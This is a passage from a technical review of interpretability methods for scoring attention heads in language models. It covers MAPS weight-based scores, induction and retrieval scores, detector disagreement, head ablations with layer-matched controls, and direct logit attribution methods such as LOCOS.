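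Most heads in a model have a static score of exactly zero on any given relation. In Llama-3.1 70B, only 118 of 5,120 heads (about 2%) score above zero for country to capital. If the dynamic scores of the other heads are also zero, the correlation includes thousands of easy agreements.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 5,002 heads score zero on both measures, and that the other 118 have independent static and dynamic scores, each spread evenly between zero and some maximum. The static score would be useless for predicting the dynamic score among those 118 heads, but the Pearson correlation over all 5,120 heads would still be about 0.75, because both measures separate the same 118 heads from the rest.

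The real scores are less evenly spread. Of the 118 heads, 92 fall below the 15% threshold and the best reaches 0.87. With most scores low and a few high, the zeros contribute less, and the same calculation probably gives a value below 0.5. Elhelo and Geva report correlations for this relation of 0.93 with fixed attention and 0.88 with free attention, so the two measures must also agree about the high-scoring heads. A correlation of 0.44 or 0.46, however, might reflect little more than agreement about which heads score zero.

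The p-values are tiny (at most 3.9 × 10⁻¹²⁸ for Llama-3.1 8B), but they only rule out a correlation of zero. With 5,120 heads, even a correlation of 0.05 would have a p-value of about 0.0003. It would be more informative to leave out the heads that score zero on both measures, or to report how many of the heads above 15% on the static score are also above 15% on the dynamic one. Elhelo and Geva did something close to leaving out the zeros for a small group of heads. Among 15 name-copying heads in GPT-2 small that were not in a known circuit, the correlation with fixed attention was 0.94. That is better evidence than a similar correlation for a whole model, because it isn't raised by a large number of heads that score zero on both measures.

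### Names that take several tokens

If the tokenizer splits a name such as "Sri Lanka" in two, earlier heads have usually added information from the first half to the second half's vector by the time it reaches a middle layer. A head that turns "France" into "Paris" may or may not process this combined vector in the same way.

Elhelo and Geva collected new lists of 30 to 301 pairs for 11 relations, with sources that take several tokens. They computed dynamic scores on these lists for GPT-2 xl and the two Pythia models, using only the prompt "This is a document about", and correlated them with the original static scores. There are 64 combinations of model, relation and type of attention, excluding the word-to-last-letter relation in GPT-2 xl, where all the static scores are very low. In 53 of them, the correlation was higher than the single-token correlation or within 0.05 of it. In the other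 11, it was lower by up to 0.13 but never below 0.63.

For country to capital, the new correlations are almost identical to the old ones. In Pythia 12B, for example, the correlation went from 0.94 to 0.93 with fixed attention and from 0.85 to 0.87 with free attention. The largest fall was for year to following year in GPT-2 xl, from 0.95 to 0.82. But the 53 correlations counted as holding up include some that were already poor and stayed poor. Word to last letter in Pythia 12B went from 0.11 to 0.09 with free attention, and name copying in the same model went from 0.38 to 0.33.

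This experiment has an advantage over the other two because it tests the static scores on pairs with longer names, which were not in the lists used to compute the scores.

### Removing the highest-scoring heads

A head's output might favour "Paris" without the model using it. To check, Elhelo and Geva measured how often the model correctly completed prompts that require a relation, such as "The capital of France is". For many relations, the prompt was a short list of examples, such as "John-> John; Donna-> Donna;", followed by a new name and an arrow. They then set the outputs of each relation's highest-scoring heads to zero and measured accuracy again.

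They ran two comparisons. In the first, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads, five times. In the second, they removed the relation's own heads and tested the model on up to five unrelated tasks. They chose control tasks that the model could do about equally well before the removal and whose heads overlapped little with the removed ones. The results below are for Pythia 12B and Llama-3.1 70B, the larger of the two models tested in each family.

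| Model and relation | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removal | After random removal | Control tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| Pythia 12B, year to following year | 56 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83, 0.79 |
| Pythia 12B, country to language | 94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Pythia 12B, adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
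| Pythia 12B, copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, name copying | 205 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.97, 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to capital | 118 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.93, 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, country to language | 133 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92, 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, object to superclass | 119 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.88, 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, noun to pronoun | 154 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93, 0.92 |

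The country-to-capital results are hard to explain unless the scores pick out heads that the model uses. Removing the selected heads from Pythia 12B eliminated its ability to match countries to capitals without reducing performance on the control tasks, while removing random heads had almost no effect on that ability. Llama-3.1 8B gives a similar result with far fewer heads. Removing 19 of its 1,024 heads lowered accuracy on capitals from 0.89 to 0.22, while accuracy on the control tasks stayed at 0.87.

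In Llama-3.1 70B, however, accuracy fell by less than a tenth in six of the 11 relations. Removing 154 heads for pronouns made no difference. Removing 133 heads for languages lowered accuracy by 6%, or about three of the 51 countries on the list. For product to company, accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.64, a difference of one product out of 39. The smaller Llama model also kept its accuracy on pronouns, and its accuracy at translating English into Spanish rose from 0.94 to 0.97 after 54 heads were removed.

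The failures for pronouns and languages probably have different causes. Pronouns have the lowest fixed-attention correlation in the 70B model, at 0.57, so the static scores may be picking the wrong heads. For languages, the correlation is 0.94 with fixed attention and 0.88 with free attention. Those heads do seem able to produce the language, but the model can answer without them. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam et al., 2025) found that language models contain several sparse sub-circuits that are each sufficient for a task, and that what a head contributes depends on the other heads. If one of these sub-circuits remains intact, the model can keep its accuracy even when every removed head does what its score suggests.

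Sometimes removing the selected heads reduced accuracy, but the effect was not very specific. Removing the heads for comparatives from Pythia 6.9B reduced accuracy from 0.52 to zero, but removing random heads also cut it to 0.25 on average. In GPT-2 xl, removing the heads for object to superclass reduced accuracy from 0.71 to 0.32, and accuracy on the one control task also fell, from 0.71 to 0.41. Three of the ten relations tested in GPT-2 xl have no control task because none met the conditions. For past tenses in Pythia 12B, accuracy on the control task was only 0.03 before any heads were removed, so it could hardly fall further.

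### What the removals test

The removals test the ranking of heads but barely test the 15% threshold. Elhelo and Geva removed heads in order of static score until accuracy reached zero or no heads with a score above zero remained, up to a limit of 150 heads (250 in Llama-3.1 70B). In Llama-3.1 8B, only five heads pass the threshold for country to capital, so 14 of the 19 they removed do not count as relation heads by their own definition. For pronouns in the 70B model, 12 heads pass and they removed 154. In GPT-2 xl, 60 heads pass the threshold for capitals, but accuracy was already zero after they removed the first 38. Reporting accuracy after removing only the heads that pass the threshold would be a simple way to test it too.

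They also removed each head's output only at the last position of the prompt, which is "is" in "The capital of France is". The heads still worked normally at "France", where they could add information about Paris for later heads to use. The correlation experiment measured heads at "France", so a small effect from removing them at "is" does not rule out a large one at "France". Removing the heads at every position would settle this, though it would also do more general damage to the model.

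The accuracy test uses the same pairs that produced the scores. A head can rank highly partly because it happens to work for the countries on the list, and removing it will then do more harm to those countries than to others. This bias is probably modest, because the scores were not fitted to the model's answers. Scoring heads on half the countries and testing on the other half would easily avoid it, as would using the lists of longer names.

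Two papers use stricter designs. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) counts an effect only if it exceeds that of matched controls on examples not used to choose the heads. For a copying task in GPT-2 small, five heads selected on one set of examples passed this test on another set, against 1,000 random draws of heads and another 1,000 matched by layer. *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also held examples back and drew its random heads from the same layers as the selected ones. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that handles sound and video as well as text, removing the top 5% of heads cut accuracy at finding a spoken number from 98.3% to zero, while removing the matched random heads left it at 96.9%.

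Matching by layer matters for MAPS because its relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers, while the random heads could come from any layer. Removing a head in layer 2 may have a different effect from removing one in layer 30 for reasons unrelated to capitals. Such layer effects are unlikely to explain a fall from 0.97 to zero, but they could explain differences of a few percentage points.

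### Newer models and other weight-based measures

Elhelo and Geva tested models that are now fairly old, the most recent being the two Llama-3.1 models from 2024. They mapped the heads of Phi-2 but reported no correlations or removals for it. Work from 2026 has compared weights with behaviour in other ways. It does not replicate the MAPS experiments, but it bears on whether reading functions from weights is sound in general.

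*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) checks the QK side, which MAPS does not cover. It looked at heads in Pythia models that showed the induction attention pattern during a run. Their weights showed that their keys drew more strongly on the output of earlier heads that attend to the previous token than the keys of other heads in the same layers did. An induction head needs this connection to find the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, so the weights match the behaviour in this case, where researchers had already worked out the mechanism.

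*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) reports similar agreement for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its method breaks a head's OV matrix into its strongest reading and writing directions and assigns concepts to them without using images. For many heads, these concepts matched the labels that an earlier method had assigned based on the heads' outputs. *From Weights to Concepts* also argues that when the two disagree, the weight-based label may be the correct one, because a method that relies on a set of images can mislabel a head whose concept is missing from the set. The same could happen with MAPS if none of the four prompts leads a head to attend to the source word.

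Raw weights can also mislead because a matrix can act strongly on directions that the residual stream hardly ever uses. For this reason, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives more weight to directions along which real data vary when it compares the OV matrices of different heads. MAPS partly addresses the problem by starting from actual token embeddings instead of arbitrary vectors. But it ignores how earlier layers change those vectors in context, which may be one reason for its weaker correlations.

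*Scaled Idempotence in Transformer Attention* (2026), the largest recent survey of head weights, covers six models, from Pythia-2.8B to Qwen3-235B, which has 6,016 heads. It looks for heads whose weights, applied twice, give roughly a multiple of the result of applying them once. Between 4% and 8% of the heads in each model came very close to this. None did when the survey paired a head's output weights with the wrong value weights, a control that keeps more of the trained structure than the random matrices used to test MAPS. In the models with 13 billion parameters or more, the multiple was negative for 69% to 76% of these heads, so most of them reverse what they read along the directions their weights act on instead of amplifying it. This pattern is a property of the weights alone, and linking it to an operation would require comparing it with what the heads do in running models, as Elhelo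 and Geva did for MAPS.

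## Scoring heads from where they attend

MAPS classifies induction heads and name-copying heads alike because it ignores where they attend. A transformer computes every head's attention pattern on each run, so one run on a suitable text is enough to score all the heads. The hard part is choosing the text and deciding which attention to count toward the score.

### The induction score

To compute induction scores, a researcher takes a sequence of L random tokens, repeats it once and runs the model on the result. For each token in the second copy, the researcher notes how much attention the head pays to the token that came just after its first occurrence. The average is the head's induction score:

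induction score = average of A[L + i, i + 1] for i = 1 to L

A is the attention pattern, and A[L + i, i + 1] is the attention that position L + i pays to position i + 1. Suppose the text is "apple lamp seven cloud apple lamp seven cloud", so that L is 4, and two heads have these invented values:

| Token in the second copy | Token that followed it the first time | Head P's attention there | Head Q's attention there |
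|---|---|---|---|
| apple | lamp | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| lamp | seven | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| seven | cloud | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| cloud | apple | 0.58 | 0.05 |

Head P's induction score is 0.62 and head Q's is 0.03. Head Q might still respond to the repetition. If it attends from the second "apple" to the first, it detects that a token has occurred before, like the heads that detect John's repeated name, but it doesn't attend to the token that came after the first "apple".

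The tokens are random so that only the repetition, and nothing the model learned in training, can help it predict "seven" after "lamp". The length of the sequence should also vary. In the example, every target is three positions back, so a head that always attends three positions back would get a perfect score without comparing any tokens.

The behavioural definition that Olsson and colleagues use has two parts, prefix matching and copying, and the score measures only prefix matching.

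The induction score needs no word lists, so it is easy to apply to any model. Neel Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* shows the score for every head in about 40 open-source models, with one heat map per model and one cell per head.

### Induction in ordinary text

A repeated random sequence makes induction unusually easy. By the tenth token of the second copy, ten tokens in a row have matched the first copy, whereas a match in ordinary prose may be a single word. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) measured how attention varied with match length across all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, using passages from four novels. Tokens that followed a one-token match received 1.7 times the usual attention at that distance. The ratio rose to 3.8 after a two-token match and to 4.6 after a longer one. Some heads responded much more sharply, such as head 18.0, whose ratio rose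 from 21 after one matching token to 176 after two.

Random sequences also give an induction head only one earlier occurrence of each token to choose from, while in prose a word like "the" may have dozens. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, found that induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B differ in how they choose among several candidates, and that the choice depends on the context. Two heads with the same induction score can therefore copy different words from the same text.

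Computing the score on ordinary text solves some of these problems, but it still counts only literal repetition. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) did this for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and found that induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers match more loosely. In a poem, one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", which shares its "ee" sound. This doesn't count toward the head's induction score because "gleam" has not appeared before. Other heads match a word with its translation, its opposite or a related family term, such as "aunt" with "uncle".

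Only the QK part of the poetry head is loose. Once the head has found the line break, its OV part copies it as a literal induction head's would. The weights used in MAPS would therefore not distinguish the two kinds of head, and the induction score would miss the looser one.

### The retrieval score

A retrieval head brings information from a relevant place in a long text into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced the usual way to find one in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2025; first version 2024). They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and then asks a question that only this sentence answers. One needle was about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. They checked that the model could not answer from memory.

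As the model writes its answer, the researcher finds the position that receives the most attention from the head at each step. The head scores a hit if that position is inside the needle and holds the same token that the model is about to write. In the notation of *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), the head retrieves token x_j when y_t = x_j and j = argmax(a_t), where y_t is the next token of the answer and a_t is the head's attention at that step. The retrieval score for one trial is

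retrieval score = (needle tokens that the head copies) / (all tokens in the needle)

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park", with one token per word, and the model repeats it correctly. When the model produces "eat", "a", "sandwich" and "Dolores", a head might attend most to the same word in the needle. But when the model produces "in", the head attends most to the start of the text, and when it produces "Park", the head attends most to "Dolores". The last case counts as a miss even though "Dolores" is part of the needle. The head's score is 4 out of 6, or 0.67.

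Wu and colleagues made three sets of needle, question and haystack. They ran each at 20 lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with the needle at ten depths, for about 600 trials per model. They averaged each head's scores and called it a retrieval head if the average exceeded 0.1. A head could average 0.1 by copying the whole needle in one trial out of ten or a tenth of the needle in every trial, so they also recorded the share of trials in which a head copied at least one token. In a version of Llama-2 7B trained further on long texts, 12 heads copied at least one token in every trial.

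The models came from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families. In each, between 3% and 6% of heads passed the threshold, and fewer than 1% scored above 0.5. Between 45% and 73% scored exactly zero.

Models derived from the same base model kept largely the same retrieval heads, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.91 between their scores. Between families, the correlations were close to zero. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences in pretraining, but the correlations would be low even if two families had equivalent heads, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. There is no reason to expect head 16.19 in Llama to do the same job as head 16.19 in Mistral.

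### Retrieval heads and induction heads

The retrieval score and the induction score partly measure the same behavior. When the model is about to write "sandwich", the last token it has written is "a". A head that scores a retrieval hit at this step attends to "sandwich" in the needle, the word after "a", which is the induction pattern. A strong induction head could get a high retrieval score from this pattern alone, provided that it doesn't attend instead to the words after other occurrences of "a" in the haystack.

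Wu and colleagues acknowledge that both scores start from copying, but they say their work differs in using larger models and focusing on answering questions about long texts. They also give examples in which removing the retrieval heads ruins a paraphrase, a task that involves little literal copying.

Oskin gives more direct evidence that these heads do more than literal matching. Oskin picked the 16 heads in Mistral-7B whose attention best predicts the model's next word, assuming that the model repeats whatever followed the current word at the earlier occurrence the heads attend to. Oskin identifies them with the retrieval heads of Wu and colleagues, and compares them with a rule that chooses the earlier occurrence with the longest run of matching words before it. In about a tenth of the cases where the heads' rule made a prediction, the heads were right and the matching rule was wrong.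 In nearly 80% of those cases, the word before the heads' chosen occurrence did not match. For instance, the heads completed "to pay the" with "coach" from an earlier "to tell the coach" in the same scene. Oskin did not measure how common non-matching occurrences are among the alternatives, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Comparing retrieval heads with random heads

Researchers use attention scores to pick candidate heads, then usually test those heads by removing them. In the long-text version of Llama-2 7B, removing the top 20 retrieval heads lowered accuracy to 63.6% on the needle test, in which the model must find a sentence hidden in a long text. Removing 20 random heads left accuracy at 94.7%. When the hidden sentence was about eating a sandwich in a park, a model that had lost its strongest retrieval heads might mention the sandwich but omit the park. After losing more,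 it made up an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

The results on other tasks are less clear. Wu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B-Instruct school maths problems and let it write out its reasoning. Removing 100 retrieval heads cut accuracy from 45.1% to 2.0%, but removing 100 random heads also cut it to 21.3%. When the model had to answer immediately, removing retrieval heads made little difference, which they attribute to its relying on what it already knew. The maths results are uninformative here because the intact model got only 2.5% right when answering immediately. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge is better evidence, because accuracy started at about 57% and stayed at 54% or higher.

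As with the relation heads in MAPS, the comparison is fairer if the random heads come from the same layers as the selected ones. Retrieval heads tend to be in the middle layers. Thirteen of Oskin's 16 heads were chosen again when the selection used a different half of the novels, and all 13 were in layers 15 to 22 of 32.

In their 2026 study of models that handle sound and video, Wang and colleagues use layer-matched controls. If their selected set has three heads in layer 18, each random set also has three heads in layer 18, drawn from those that are not retrieval heads. They average over three random sets and report only the additional damage:

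additional drop = (mean score after removing matched random heads) − (score after removing the selected heads)

They also compare the selected heads with heads chosen for a different function. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, they removed 14 heads that ranked in the top 20 for finding both spoken and displayed numbers. The additional drop on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, was 22.3 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for 14 heads selected for finding natural images. The large drop is therefore specific to the first group and doesn't result from removing just any heads with a high attention score.

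Statistical comparisons between heads also need to account for layer. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, tested whether retrieval heads in Llama-2 7B have larger query weights than other heads. The p-value was 0.000007 when the test treated the 1,024 heads as independent, but 0.43 when Bayram shuffled the labels "retrieval" and "non-retrieval" within each layer. The apparent difference between kinds of head could easily be a difference between layers.

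### Detectors that disagree

Wu and colleagues' score is one of several ways to detect retrieval heads from attention. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues measure attention from the question on examples from realistic tasks. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) show that most such scores fit a single formula with three choices. The score can measure attention from the question or from the answer as the model writes it. It can record only where the attention peaks or sum all the attention on the evidence. It can average over examples or count how often a head ranks near the top.

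| Detector | Attention measured from | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Each token of the answer | Peak on the token about to be written |
| Zhang and colleagues | The question | Total attention on the evidence |
| Park and colleagues | The answer | Total attention on the evidence |
| Wang and colleagues | The question | Total attention on the evidence, minus the total for an uninformative question |
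| Bayram, first detector | The point where the answer begins | Peak anywhere in the needle |
| Bayram, second detector | The tokens of the answer | Attention back to the needle |

A head may attend to the evidence whatever the question is, because of the evidence's position or because it contains a number. The simpler scores include this attention, but Wang and colleagues' score removes it by subtracting the attention the head gives the evidence under an uninformative question.

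Park and colleagues tested the choices on image-reading models that had to draw a box around an object described in words. For each version of the score, they removed the 20 highest-ranked heads. Measuring from the answer instead of the question made the biggest difference, and removing the heads found this way did more damage. The other two choices mattered little. However, Zhang and colleagues report that measuring from the question improves retrieval from long texts. The best detector may depend on the task, so it is risky to treat any one detector's output as the definitive list of a model's retrieval heads.

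Bayram's comparison shows that two detectors can pick out quite different heads on the same task. The needle was "The secret passphrase is", followed by five random characters. The two detectors in the table shared 22% of the retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B and 47% of those in OLMo-2 7B. These percentages are the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. For two lists of equal length, 22% by this measure means that about 36% of the heads on each list are also on the other, and 47% means about 64%. The first detector found 59 heads in Qwen, so about 21 would be shared. Two random lists of 59 from the model's 784 heads would share four or five. The overlap is therefore well above chance, though most of the heads found in Qwen are on only one list.

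Even with the first detector alone, the number of retrieval heads found in OLMo-2 ranged from 81 to 95, depending on the text lengths used. Rounding the model's weights to 8 bits had little effect, and 86 of 91 heads stayed the same.

The disagreement affected one of Bayram's main experiments. Most current models encode position by rotating queries and keys, some dimensions quickly and others slowly. Bayram disabled some of the slowest dimensions in half of Mistral-7B's retrieval heads to test whether the model needs those dimensions to find distant text. With heads from the first detector, accuracy fell by only 20.5 points, and disabling the same dimensions in supposedly unrelated heads in the same layers cut it to 58.5%. With heads from the second detector, accuracy fell to zero, and the change to unrelated heads had no effect. The first detector had probably missed many of the important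 heads, leaving some of them in the control group. Matching controls by layer cannot prevent this, because the detector still determines which heads count as unrelated.

Broader conclusions can hold even when detectors identify different heads. In Qwen and OLMo, Bayram's findings about the size of the query weights went in the same direction with both detectors. Removing all the heads found by the first detector also reduced OLMo's accuracy from 100% to zero, while removing random heads made no difference. In Qwen, accuracy fell only to 58%, which may be because the detector missed some heads or because other heads took over. Bayram worked alone, and no one has independently replicated these experiments.

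Comparing only the heads at the top of two lists can exaggerate small changes near the cutoff, so Wang and colleagues also compare the full rankings. They inserted the same six-digit number into a video as either speech or on-screen text, and scored the heads with the same detector in both cases. In eight models, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.88 to 0.92, and 69% to 83% of the top 5% of heads were the same. The correlations were lower between spoken digits and natural images. In these experiments, changing the kind of information changed the list more than changing the medium did. Bayram's results suggest that changing the detector can have an even larger effect, although the two studies used different models.

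Full rankings of heads are hard to compare when most scores are zero, because tied heads have no defined order. In Qwen, 86% of heads scored exactly zero on Bayram's first detector, so a rank correlation would have meant little. In OLMo, where zeros were less common, the correlation between the two detectors was only 0.54.

### How heads divide their attention

Induction and retrieval scores are used to find heads that show one chosen kind of behaviour. Oskin also started from the heads themselves, sorting everything that each head in Mistral-7B attends to into twelve categories, according to where the attended token stood in relation to the current one. Oskin used 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from the four novels. Oskin calls the categories operations, but they describe only where a head reads from, not what it writes.

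About 60% of all attention went to attention sinks, such as the first token of a text. Since a head's attention always adds up to 1, it has to go somewhere even when there is nothing useful to read, and it usually goes to a sink. Oskin left the sinks out and divided up the rest:

| Where the attention goes | Share outside the sinks |
|---|---|
| The current token itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
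| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 64 tokens back | 19.1% |
| Content words at least 65 tokens back | 18.4% |
| Words like "the", commas and line breaks at least 65 tokens back | 17.3% |
| The token after an earlier match (induction) | 3.4% |
| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting and matching quotation marks | 5.8% |

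The table combines some of the twelve categories and includes distant function words, which Oskin counted separately as a remainder.

For the median head, the largest category received only 23% of the attention outside the sinks. Oskin classed one head as nearly pure, 18 as mixed and the other 1,005 as diffuse. A map that labelled each head by its largest category would leave out more than three-quarters of a typical head's attention outside the sinks. It would also give 490 heads the same label, "distant content words", from which a reader could learn little about what any of them does.

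The result depends on how finely the categories divide the text. When Oskin merged them into four families, 191 heads became nearly pure, all of them attending to nearby tokens. Broad categories can also make a specialized head look diffuse. A head may attend to many kinds of place for a single purpose, and classifying it by distance would hide that purpose. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that picks out the correct answer to multiple-choice questions. On other texts, it attends to different things, such as the next speaker in a dialogue. Their best guess is that it always finds the content the model is about to repeat.

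Other heads do seem to have several unrelated jobs. Luger and colleagues found one that attends from a line break to the previous line break, which helps the model keep track of line width. The same head also attends from the second part of a long word or a year to the first, such as from "776" to "1" in 1776. They tried every year and found that it attends strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

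The same head can appear under several operations, so a table with a separate score for each head and operation is better than one label per head. Averages over ordinary text are still a poor guide to rare operations. Induction gets little attention overall partly because few words in a novel repeat an earlier phrase, but when one does, a head may attend very strongly to the right place. Oskin's figures come from one model reading fiction and would probably differ for computer code.

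### What attention leaves open

If a head attends to "France", it could be copying "France", promoting "Paris" or lowering the score of either. A suppression head and a copying head can therefore have identical attention scores.

The amount of attention is also a poor measure of how much a head writes. A head's output depends on the attention weight multiplied by the vector it reads, and that vector may be small or have little effect. Sinks are the clearest example, since they receive most of the attention but carry almost no information about the text. Oskin also tested whether heads that read nearby tokens help predict the next word by simple copying. Nearby tokens receive about half the attention outside the sinks, but the nearest ones improved predictions by at most 0.08 percentage points, compared with about 1.6 points for the 16 retrieval heads.

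Earlier heads may have added information to the attended word's vector, so the word alone doesn't show what a head is reading. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had written information about Zambia at the position of the "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention dropped from 0.87 to 0.08.

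A head can attend to the part of the text that seems most relevant without contributing to the answer. *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on patterns such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", which continues with "risk". Many heads attended mainly to the odd word out. In Llama-3.1 70B, removing the 800 heads that best fit this description lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it to below 50%. The random sets were matched only in size, so part of the difference could come from which layers the heads were in. But removing heads that attended to the repeated words lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, and removing heads chosen for their effect on the answer lowered it far more.

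The retrieval score requires the attended token to match the one the model writes, but a match doesn't show that the head helped produce that token, since the whole model produces it. If ten heads attend most to "sandwich" just before the model writes it, all ten get a hit, even if only one of them made the word more likely. Heads that help retrieve the word without attending most to it get no hit, and finding them requires measuring each head's output.

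## Scoring heads from what they write during a run

Direct logit attribution measures how much a head's output raises or lowers a given token's logit. The logit is a sum of terms, and the measure is the head's term in that sum.

### One head and one source position

A head's output is also a sum, with one term for each position it attends to. Suppose the model is at position t and about to write token y. Let x_j be the vector the head reads at an earlier position j, and u_y the column of the unembedding matrix for y. The contribution of position j through this head is

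contribution(j) = A[t, j] · (x_j · W_OV · u_y)

The first factor is the attention weight. The second is how much the head would add to the logit of y if it gave position j all its attention. MAPS computes this second factor for its table M, but starts from a token's embedding instead of the vector the model has computed at position j during the run. MAPS therefore estimates what a head could write, while direct logit attribution measures what it wrote in one run.

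A head with a negative contribution lowers the score of y. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes such a head in a model that places digits in a grid. If a digit is already in a column, the head lowers that digit's score for every cell of the column and slightly raises it in neighbouring columns.

A head's contributions can also be added up over a stretch of text. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that asks for English and a user who asks for French. For each head, they compared how much each instruction added to the logit of the reply's first token. In heads where the user's instruction added more, they strengthened what the head reads from the system prompt and weakened what it reads from the user. On one set of simple conflicts,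 the share of Llama-3.1-8B's replies that followed the system prompt rose from 6.8% to 83.5%.

The normalisation step before the unembedding makes these contributions inexact. Researchers usually take the scale from the intact run and apply it to each head's output, as if the scale would stay the same without that head. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared this shortcut with the true direct effect, which they measured by subtracting a head's output from the final vector, normalising again and recomputing the logit. In GPT-2 small, the shortcut was off by 49% of the average size of the effect. When they replaced normalisation with a fixed scale and briefly retrained the model, the error disappeared.

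The error can be large because a change of scale affects the whole logit. If the other components contribute 20 to a logit and removing a head changes the scale by 1%, the logit moves by 0.2, which may be more than the head itself added. The ranking of heads can be correct despite such errors, but small differences between their scores mean little.

Contributions add up in logits, not in probabilities, as *IG-Lens* (2026) points out. Adding 1 to a token's logit raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 1% to only 2.7%. Probabilities also depend on the other logits, so a head that adds 1 to every logit seems to support the right answer but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, corrects for this by subtracting the average unembedding vector from u_y.

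### Logit-contribution scoring

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) uses direct logit attribution to find retrieval heads. Its method, LOCOS, is meant to find heads that help produce an answer without attending to the answer's own words. The paper uses the NoLiMa benchmark, which hides a fact in a long text, like the needle test, but asks about it in different words.

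In one illustration, the text links a character called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower, and the model has to answer "Yuki". Head A gives "Eiffel Tower" 0.30 of its attention and head B gives it 0.08, so a score based on attention would rank head A first. But head A adds nothing to the logit of "Yuki", because its OV matrix writes in an unrelated direction, while head B adds 1.3. If each head gave those words all its attention, head B would add about 16 and head A would still add nothing.

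Head B most likely passes on information about Yuki that earlier layers have already added to the vector at "Eiffel Tower". Gema and colleagues describe the head as turning "Eiffel Tower" into "Yuki", but its OV matrix is the same for every text, so it can't contain a link that exists only in this one. If head B is only passing information on, it might look like an ordinary copying head in MAPS.

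LOCOS calculates each head's score from its contributions in three steps. For a needle of n tokens in a text of N tokens:

needle part = sum of the contributions from the n needle positions

background part = n / (N − n) × sum of the contributions from all other positions

LOCOS score = average of (needle part − background part) over all answer steps

An answer step is one where the model writes a correct answer token. The average excludes trials where the model recovered half or less of the right answer. The factor n / (N − n) scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle.

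Gema and colleagues give an illustrative example for head 16.1 of Qwen3-8B, with a 12-token needle in a text of 3,000 tokens. The needle contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. Scaled to 12 tokens, the background contribution is 58.3 × 12 / 2,988, or 0.23, so the contrast at this step is about 4.5.

Subtracting the background removes heads that boost the answer whatever they read, for instance because it is a common word. But because the score measures contribution per token, the head in the example scores high even though more than nine-tenths of what it adds to "Yuki" comes from outside the needle.

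LOCOS also doesn't distinguish between positions inside the needle. If the needle includes the name "Yuki", a head that attends to the name and copies it will score well, and so will a head that gets the answer from "Eiffel Tower". Publishing the contributions from each position for the top heads would separate the two.

### Removing the top heads from six models

Gema and colleagues tested Qwen3 (8B, 14B and 32B), Gemma-3 (12B and 27B) and OLMo-3.1 32B. They scored each model's heads on texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, removed the highest-scoring heads and asked the model 800 new NoLiMa questions. They graded the answers with ROUGE-L, the fraction of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer.

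For comparison, they removed heads chosen by Wu and colleagues' retrieval score, which requires a head to attend most to the very token that the model writes. They computed this score both on ordinary needle tests and on NoLiMa. These are the ROUGE-L results for Qwen3-8B:

| Heads removed | Chosen by LOCOS | Chosen by Wu and colleagues' score, ordinary needles | Chosen by Wu and colleagues' score, NoLiMa |
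|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.401 |
| 5 | 0.321 | 0.406 | 0.428 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.292 | 0.337 |

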